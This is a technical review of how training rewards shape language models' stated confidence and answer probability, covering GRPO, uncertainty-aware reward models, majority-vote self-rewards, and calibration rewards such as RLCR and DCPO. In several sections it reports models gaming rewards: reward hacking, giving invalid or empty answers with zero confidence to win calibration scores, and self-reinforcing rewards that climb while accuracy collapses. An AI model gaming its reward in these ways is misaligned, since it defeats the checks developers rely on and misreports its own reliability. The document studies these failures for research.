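In Tran's pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, asking again moved stated confidence and answer probability in opposite directions for 51 of 200 questions. This could not happen if both increased with a single internal quantity, so at least one of them must depend on something else.

The other influence need not be a second estimate of correctness. An answer that already appears in the conversation is easier to predict, so repeating it can raise its probability without any new evidence. A model could also have one internal estimate that several readouts reflect with different distortions. Kumaran's steering test is stronger evidence for separate internal signals, because steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed Gemma 4's decisions. However, the test covers only one model and one set of questions.

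Stated confidence and answer probability are not interchangeable, even if the model has only one internal estimate. Calibrating one does not necessarily calibrate the other. For models that answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, Kumaran's results suggest that answer probability is better for finding likely errors and stated confidence is better for predicting abstention. For reasoning models, stated confidence was often better for predicting correctness too, so a developer would have to compare the two measures on the task at hand.

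## How a single training reward changes confidence

Language models rarely withhold an answer, even when a prompt sets a high penalty for errors. One likely cause is how developers score them in tests and in training.

### Right-or-wrong grading

If a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. For example, a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

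Kalai and colleagues hold this kind of grading partly responsible for false output. The benchmarks they list as giving no credit for "I don't know" include the hardest part of MATH, Omni-MATH, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). In these three tests, a language model does some or all of the marking and may accept a wrong answer that sounds right, which slightly raises the expected score from guessing.

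The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. A threshold of zero gives ordinary grading, with no penalty for errors. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, as in the earlier choice between answering and abstaining. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. The paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile from a probability of two thirds.

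Kalai and colleagues want to add such thresholds to established tests, because a separate test of honesty would leave the old incentive in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and extends it to reward models, arguing that they favour confident and fluent answers over accurate ones.

A benchmark affects a model only through the choices of developers who want a high score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the same right-or-wrong mark is the training reward, so it changes the weights directly. This may be why stating a penalty in the prompt had so little effect on the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested. Adding a threshold to a test may therefore reveal a model's habit of guessing but not correct it.

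Changing the training reward is more direct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR. This creates the same incentive as the threshold scheme, because multiplying every score in that scheme by 1 − t and adding t gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. With t = 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75, so answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 75%. The paper reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

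Such a reward can reinforce an abstention only if the model produces one during training, so it has no abstentions to reinforce in a model that always guesses. Supervised training on abstentions can help, though the paper warns that it needs care. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses varying the threshold between prompts, but describes this as unstable and rewards stated confidence instead.

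A single threshold also requires little self-knowledge, because a model can get the full reward if it can tell whether its chance of being right is above 75%. Distinguishing 76% from 99% does not increase the reward.

### Confidence before and after RLVR

Ordinary RLVR has no reward for abstaining. It often uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and a checker marks each one 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's marks. It then raises the probability of responses with a positive result and lowers the probability of the others. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

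If all eight responses are wrong, every result is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. A model that is consistently wrong about something therefore gets no direct signal to become less confident about it. Because of the standardisation, a penalty for errors also leads to the same updates as the equivalent reward for abstaining.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. The model answered without a separate thinking stage. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

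They also report that positive calibration error (PCE), a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. PCE resembles expected calibration error (ECE) but counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The paper's text gives these figures as results for AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but they match the average over five mathematics benchmarks. On AIME24 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

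The next table averages the paper's results for each benchmark. Two averages differ from the paper's summary, which lists answer probability's ECE after training as 0.248 and its AUROC before training as 0.796.

| Average over five benchmarks | Answer probability, before | Answer probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
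| ECE (lower is better) | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE (lower is better) | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Overall calibration error fell for both readouts because accuracy rose more than confidence. In the same paper's tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, GRPO lowered ECE in nine of ten model-benchmark combinations. PCE rose for answer probability but fell for stated confidence. Whether RLVR appears to damage calibration therefore depends on the measure and readout used.

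The rise in PCE is harder to interpret because the reported values don't fit the printed formula. Under that formula, PCE is one part of ECE and can never exceed it, but after training PCE was 0.362 and ECE was 0.263. The paper may divide by the number of overconfident answers rather than all answers. If so, PCE could rise even as fewer answers were overconfident, as long as the remaining ones had larger gaps between confidence and accuracy.

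The average confidence of 0.98 must also come from a different measure or different answers than the reported ECE of 0.370. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and with an accuracy of 42.5% on AIME24, that gap would be more than 0.55.

After GRPO, stated confidence became worse at separating right from wrong answers on all five mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.566 to 0.475, slightly worse than chance. This loss matters more than a shift in average confidence, because rescaling can't restore a lost ranking. On three coding benchmarks, however, AUROC rose, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench.

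### Whether the best policy is a single response

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into this form of training. Their first proposition is that, without a term that rewards variety, any policy with the highest expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response.

As a counterexample, suppose "4" and "The answer is 4" are both correct replies to a question. A model that always writes the first earns 1 every time, and so does a model that chooses between them by tossing a coin. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so any model that gives only correct responses is optimal. The proof uses the theorem that a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, which here is a policy with only one response. Other points can reach the same maximum, as the paper's appendix states, so the proposition shows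 only that a single-response optimum exists.

A model can be overconfident only on questions it can't reliably get right. If it always wrote the same correct response to a question, a confidence of 1 would be accurate.

Suppose a group of questions look the same to the model, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model writes A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

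which is highest at q = 1. The best policy always writes A, with an answer probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Here the optimum is unique. Pretraining would have a different effect on the same questions, because cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.6. This example supports the paper's conclusion better than its proposition does, although it applies to answer probability and not to stated confidence, which the model could still put at 60%.

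Ma and colleagues separately argue that a model may answer new questions wrongly with high confidence. Training produces large gaps between the scores of different responses, and similar questions will have similar gaps, even when a small change to the question changes its correct answer. This is plausible, but they do not prove how often it happens.

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions relative to each other, so the policy does not collapse onto one of them. In the example with A and B, a reference model that writes A 60% of the time would move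 to about 65% with β = 1 and to 92% with β = 0.1. Ma and colleagues set this penalty to zero, which removed one possible limit on confidence. Their remedy is to reward the answer and the stated confidence separately.

### Reward models learned from human preferences

Many tasks, such as writing a letter, have no automatic check. People instead compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response they prefer. In the usual Bradley–Terry method, the reward model gives each response a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is

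1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores response A 2 points above response B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 88%. Equal scores give 50%. They can mean that the two responses are equally good, that people disagree about them, or that the reward model has never seen anything similar. The language model is then trained to get a high score, but that score mixes an estimate of quality with the reward model's uncertainty about it.

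*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the training labels can lose information too. An annotator who leans 51% towards A and one who leans 99% towards A both record that A is better. How much information is lost depends on what the 51% describes. If 51 of 100 people prefer A, their labels preserve the split, and the loss function can recover it. If one person is almost undecided but always reports the likelier side, their labels look the same as those of someone who is certain.

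Uncertainty in the score matters because training searches for responses with high scores. Among many responses of similar quality, the one with the highest score is probably one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising but the quality of the responses does not. It is most likely for unusual responses, where the reward model's estimates are least reliable.

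A distributional reward model gives a probability distribution over the reward instead of one number. To turn the distribution into a cautious reward, the paper imagines an adversary who may replace it with a more pessimistic one, but who pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence for doing so. The worst case is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

and for a normal distribution this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The table compares a response with a reliable score to one with a higher but doubtful score.

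| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Cautious reward, β = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Cautious reward, β = 5 | 0.996 | 1.4 |

With β = 0.5, using the cautious reward reverses the ranking. With β = 5, the adversary is penalized so heavily that the cautious reward stays close to the mean, and B remains ahead. The paper uses the same β for the penalty that keeps a language model near its reference model, so that developers don't have to tune a second setting, and describes this as a simplification. How far the language model may move and how much to distrust the reward are separate choices, so the two values need not be equal.

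The formula also connects several older rules for ensembles of reward models. A very large β gives the average score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble. A common shortcut, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, is exact for a normal distribution but can fail for others. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With β = 0.25, the exact cautious reward is about −0.6, but the shortcut gives about −1.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The paper still recommends the shortcut for small ensembles, because they give poor estimates of anything more detailed than the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

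The case for subtracting the variance comes from the danger of reward hacking, since the mathematics of uncertainty alone does not require caution. The same paper derives an optimistic reward from a Bayesian argument in which the probability that a response counts as a success rises exponentially with its reward. Averaging over the uncertain reward then *adds* the variance divided by 2β, because the chance of a very high reward outweighs the chance of a low one. With β = 0.5, response B would get 2.5 points.

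Subtracting the variance from the reward helps only if the variance measures the reward model's lack of knowledge. If it also includes ordinary disagreement among people, a language model will learn to avoid contested subjects, even those the reward model has learned well. An ensemble also misses any error that all its members share.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies a similar idea during training. Its reward model gives a mean and a spread for the reward of each response. Software keeps a running list of these distributions, estimates how uncertain each new reward is relative to the most recent entries, and lowers the reward more when the uncertainty is higher. This steers the language model towards responses whose rewards are less uncertain.

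Both methods separate quality from uncertainty inside the reward model, then combine them into one number for training. In the table, response B has a cautious reward of 0.5 when β is 0.5, and so would a mediocre response whose quality is certain to be 0.5. The language model may learn to avoid both, but the reward does not distinguish a mediocre response from one whose quality is uncertain.

### Confidence used as the reward

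Answer keys are expensive, and nobody may know the answers to the hardest problems, so some developers use a model's own confidence as its training reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into two groups.

Certainty-based rewards are calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its response. RENT, for example, averages the entropy of the model's predictions over all the tokens and uses the negative of that average as the reward. Other methods use the probability of the whole response, or the gap in probability between the two most likely candidates for each token of the answer.

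Ensemble-based rewards come from agreement among samples. A method called TTRL introduced majority voting for this purpose. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Responses that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Neither kind of reward depends on whether the answer is true. Let s be the share of the model's responses that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised the majority-vote reward at each step, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous model, the new share would be

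s × exp(1/β) / (s × exp(1/β) + 1 − s)

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer otherwise. With β = 1, each step multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72. The last row of the table shows the result of using the same procedure with a true answer key.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the wrong answer, majority-vote reward | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
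| Accuracy, majority-vote reward | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Accuracy, true answer key | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |

The average majority-vote reward rises from 0.60 to 0.97 while accuracy falls almost to zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. Real training moves only part of the way to each of these values, so the table shows the direction of change but not its speed.

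He et al. prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated updates raise the majority answer's share to 100%. Different ways of reaching that answer keep their original proportions, so the model becomes certain of the answer but can still reach it in different ways. They call this process sharpening and extend the analysis to certainty-based rewards.

### Early gains and later collapse

Sharpening can raise accuracy without teaching a model anything new. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time on each of 100 problems. If its more common answer is right on 70 problems and its less common answer on the other 30, its average accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%. Once it always gives its more common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%.

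He and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition benchmarks, training with majority votes at first matched or exceeded training with true answers. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses per problem and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

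The form of the failure depended on the reward. Performance declined slowly under majority voting and under a reward for predictions far from uniform. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each added token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. In both of these last cases, the model raised its measured confidence by changing how it wrote, without becoming more certain of its answers.

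Sharpening corrected few answers when the model was trained on single problems. He et al. picked 25 problems and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one, using a certainty-based reward. On 22 of the problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its most likely answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

They also trained the model on six problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems nevertheless changed from wrong to right. These were the two test problems on which the model had improved when trained on them alone, so it was already more confident in their correct answers. This shows that sharpening on one problem can spread to others, but a test on problems where the model was more confident in the wrong answer might have shown errors spreading too.

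Sharpening therefore helps if the starting model's confident answers are mostly right and does harm if they are mostly wrong. He et al. propose measuring how many steps a model can train on such rewards before it collapses, and report that this number predicts how much the model will gain from reinforcement learning.

Their theorem does not explain the collapse, because it assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. Under that assumption, accuracy in the 100-problem example would rise to 70% and stay there. If accuracy falls after rising, some majority answers must have changed from right to wrong.

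In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this change in three Qwen3 models. The share of majority answers that were correct declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. When the researchers used the true answers to remove every problem whose majority answer was wrong, training became stable. Rewarding wrong majority answers was therefore a main cause of the collapse, but the experiment does not explain how correct majority answers became wrong.

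### How errors spread between problems

Ding (2026) proposed an explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. It starts from another finding by He and colleagues, that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds that the network answers + on problem i are

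zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. In a language model, v might be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. The constant λ is the strength of v's influence. Each uᵢ gets a training signal only when its problem comes up, so with N problems it gets 1/N of the total, while v gets a signal every time.

At the start, half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so their effects on the shared parameter cancel. Random variation then shifts the parameter slightly towards +. With three samples per problem, the average force of the majority-vote reward on a problem is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the answer it leans towards. This force grows until p reaches 79% and shrinks after that. While the problems are below 79%, a small shift towards + strengthens the force from those leaning towards + and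 weakens the force from the others, so the imbalance grows. Above 79%, the same shift has the opposite effect and the imbalance shrinks.

The outcome depends on whether the problems get past 79% before the imbalance is large enough to reverse some of their answers. More problems mean that each one sharpens more slowly, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately

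ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F\*/F))

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F is the starting force and F\* is the force at 79%.

Simulations matched this formula. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Its closeness to 512 is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ. Increasing the starting probability from 54% to 75% raised the critical number from 189 to 8,740, and simulated models that started above 79% never collapsed. Runs collapsed even though the majority had been right on 80% of the problems at the start. In those runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem, and the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%.

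Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary version often collapsed, and did so more often when trained on more problems. Another version, built so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its answer, had almost no shared preference for either answer and never collapsed. Adding such a preference back caused collapse, which is good causal evidence for the mechanism in this network.

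Predictions for individual networks were less successful. Ding measured each network after brief training on true answers but before reinforcement learning. A simulation based on these measurements correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so Ding has not yet shown that the theory explains the results of He and colleagues.

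To stop the Transformer from giving the same answer every time, Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. The answers then varied, but accuracy still fell to chance because they came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task. A model can thus look confident and give varied answers even when its confidence is unrelated to correctness.

### External checks

Taking the reward from something outside the model prevents self-reinforcing errors more reliably. For many problems, checking a solution is far easier than finding one. A computer can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points, run a program against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof in the proof assistant Lean within seconds. He et al. note that a compiler does not become less reliable as the model improves, whereas a reward based on confidence is limited by what the model already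 knows.

They report that rewards from verification kept improving a model without the usual collapse, but they call this evidence preliminary. Checks also vary in how external they are. If the model judges its own solutions, an error it makes in both solving and judging will still earn a reward. Some methods instead reward a model for predicting the next part of an existing text. This standard is external, but it is only what somebody wrote, so if the text repeats the myth that people use ten per cent of their brain, the model would be rewarded for predicting the myth.

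When only people can supply the true answers, a developer can pay for a few of them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* proposes choosing the problems where the true answer would change the update most. Suppose five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the true answer reverses every reward. If they are also wrong, all eight responses get the same reward and the update is cancelled. The paper measures the change as the distance between the standardised rewards with and without the true answer, which is about 5.7 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. If the majority is right, the distance is zero and there is no reason to pay for the answer.

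A developer can't calculate this distance without knowing the answer, so the method trains two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's activations, the lengths of its responses and how its answers split. The true answers already obtained serve as training labels. If the majority answer to a problem is probably correct, the method keeps the majority-vote reward. It uses true answers for the most valuable of the other problems and discards the rest. With true answers for 20% of the problems, this consistently improved on majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with true answers for every problem.

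The method separates how strongly the model's responses agree from how likely the majority is to be right. Majority voting treats these as one signal. An external check separates them more directly, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. If a proof checker gives a model 1 for a valid proof and 0 for either a failed attempt or an admission that it can't find a proof, the model still does best by always attempting one.

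## Calibration methods and separate rewards for answer and confidence

If training doesn't reward a model for expressing uncertainty, a developer can correct the model's confidence scores after training or change the reward to favor honest scores.

### Rescaling after training

Temperature scaling takes the least work of any correction and leaves the model unchanged. A developer collects questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on them, and uses it for every new question. This can remove general overconfidence, but it adds no information about individual answers.

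Suppose a model answers two kinds of question equally often. It gets every question of the first kind right and 40% of the second kind, but it has the same confidence in all its answers. Rescaling changes that confidence to 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Confidences of 1 for the first kind and 0.4 for the second would also be perfectly calibrated, with a lower Brier score of 0.12, the average of 0 and 0.24. No function of the original confidence can produce this improvement, because it would give every answer the same new confidence.

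Temperature scaling can do slightly more when there are several options, because the top answer's new probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives. If the top answer has 60% and a single alternative has 40%, a temperature of 2 lowers the top answer to 55%. If a hundred alternatives share the 40% equally, the same temperature lowers it to 11%.

A correction can also stop working when the mix of questions changes. If 90% of new questions are of the second kind, accuracy falls to 46% but the rescaled confidence stays at 0.7. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that calibration is always relative to a set of questions. Telling the two kinds of question apart requires another source of information, such as the activations that the steering repair uses.

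### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make confidence part of the training reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

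z − (q − z)²

A correct answer given with confidence q earns a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The rewards are 0.99 and −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.75 and −0.25 at 0.5.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence is honest. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so answers that are more likely to be correct still earn more. With honest confidence, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25.

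Without the separate point for correctness, an honest report would earn −p(1 − p), which is the same for a certainly wrong answer as for a certainly right one. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model already trained with RLVR. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails in this role because it has no upper limit. Replacing the Brier term with it gives an honest report an expected reward of

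p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is sure to be wrong, reported with a confidence of 0, receives a reward of 0. An answer with an even chance of being correct receives 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer receives a higher average reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to exploit this incentive to answer wrongly. The model had to predict a draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With logarithmic loss, it nearly always gave the invalid answer, so it had perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. With the Brier term, it got 34.4% right and its ECE was 0.02. On ordinary questions, logarithmic loss did not cause this collapse, but it led to slightly lower accuracy and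 worse calibration. A model may therefore not learn to answer wrongly even when it has an incentive to.

RLCR is closely related to the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If every score in their scheme is multiplied by 1 − t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, an error earns −t and abstaining earns 0. Suppose a model with confidence q answers whenever q is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one earns −q²/2, half the RLCR reward in each case. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves the general relationship. RLCR in effect rewards good decisions at every threshold, so distinguishing 76% confidence from 99% now raises the reward.

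The same paper trains models to answer or abstain given an explicit confidence target. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this gave less overconfidence and a higher average score than RLCR. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced overconfidence but lowered the score.

### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. To vary the evidence, they removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with several ways of estimating the RLVR model's confidence. For one of these, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether an answer was correct. The other tasks in the table are six sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense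 questions.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
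| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but answer probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR did. Rescaling answer probability would have kept its ranking of the answers and could have removed most of its calibration error, but the comparison does not include a rescaled version. RLCR has a clearer advantage on the other tasks, although its ECE of 0.21 there is still high.

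The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, while asking the RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A finer reward signal also helped, since a model that received a reward of 0.5 for abstaining ended with an ECE of 0.31 when it had to answer every question.

After training on mathematics, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). Adding a short supervised stage before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78 as well, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it not to do this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

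### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that joint rewards such as RLCR's put accuracy and calibration in conflict. Their proposition applies to an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its correct responses. Lowering its average confidence requires making high-confidence responses less likely. These responses are more often correct, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the gradient for better calibration points against the gradient for accuracy.

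The proof leaves out part of the calibration gradient. Its calibration objective compares average confidence c with the model's current accuracy a, which also changes when the weights change. The appendix defines the objective this way but then differentiates only with respect to confidence, as if accuracy were fixed. With squared error and the missing term restored, the inner product of the two gradients is

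2(c − a) × a(1 − a) × (1 − d)

where d is the model's average confidence in correct responses minus its average confidence in wrong ones. This is positive for any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The difference d could equal 1 only if every correct response had a confidence of 1 and every wrong one a confidence of 0, and then the model would not be overconfident. So under the paper's own assumptions, the gradients agree.

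For example, suppose a model gives correct responses a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, and is right half the time. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% by making correct responses more common, average confidence rises only to 0.91, and the gap shrinks to 0.31.

A joint reward could still hinder learning in practice. RLCR gives the whole response a single reward, so good reasoning followed by a badly chosen confidence is rewarded less. At a confidence of q, a correct answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one, which is only 0.2 when q is 0.1. This could slow learning on hard problems, although standard GRPO offsets much of the effect by dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within each group.

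Ma and colleagues avoid the problem with decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. DCPO trains the tokens before the marker only on whether the answer is correct, and those after it only on how close the confidence is to a target. The target is halfway between the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of correct responses in its group. If six of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

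The confidence reward is the negative absolute distance from this target, which does not favour honest reports. Reporting the median target minimises expected absolute error, so a model that can't tell which of those eight responses are correct maximises its expected reward by reporting 0.875, although its chance of being right is 0.75. With squared distance, the best report would be 0.75. The paper's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does not cover DCPO's reward.

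DCPO nevertheless worked well in the paper's tests of Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after it. RLCR reached 0.139, so the two methods differed mainly in accuracy, with 60.8% for DCPO and 56.5% for RLCR. The paper's ablation is better evidence for separate rewards than the proof is. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

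In contrast, Damani and colleagues got worse confidence estimates when they applied a calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence than when they used the joint reward. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC 0.53, both worse than with the joint reward. This does not directly contradict the DCPO result, because their experiment started from a model that had already finished RLVR, whereas DCPO trains the answer and the confidence at the same time.

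DCPO still uses one set of weights, so an update for confidence can affect reasoning. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCal, which trains the language model with ordinary GRPO and saves its activations and the marks for its answers. A small separate network then learns to predict correctness from the activations. The paper compares the methods on Qwen3-8B.

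| Method | Accuracy relative to CoCal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | −9.9 points | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | −5.0 points | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| CoCal | 0 | 0.096 | 0.896 |

In this comparison, RLCR was better calibrated than DCPO but again less accurate. The figures come from the developers of a competing method, but Ma and colleagues also report that DCPO is more accurate than RLCR. CoCal needs access to the model's activations and does not change the confidence stated in the model's output.

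### Starting from high confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward low confidence only if the model sometimes states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before this training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers. They show that training raises or lowers the probability of a particular confidence value, on average, in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model states 0.4 in one of every hundred responses, only about 8% of groups of eight responses will contain that value.

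In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, because the model mostly moved between a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues also had less success with Qwen3-8B than with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, getting ECE down only to 0.23 on HotpotQA. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that in a lightly tuned attempt with a 14-billion-parameter model, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps.

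As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question, replace the stated confidences with targets like DCPO's, and choose equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model also learns to give low and middling scores. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from those with correct answers. Across 16 benchmarks, the added stage improved the calibration and discrimination of five training methods, including RLCR and DCPO, at similar accuracy.

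### Honesty reports with their own reward

A separate reward can also cover statements that have no simple answer key. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

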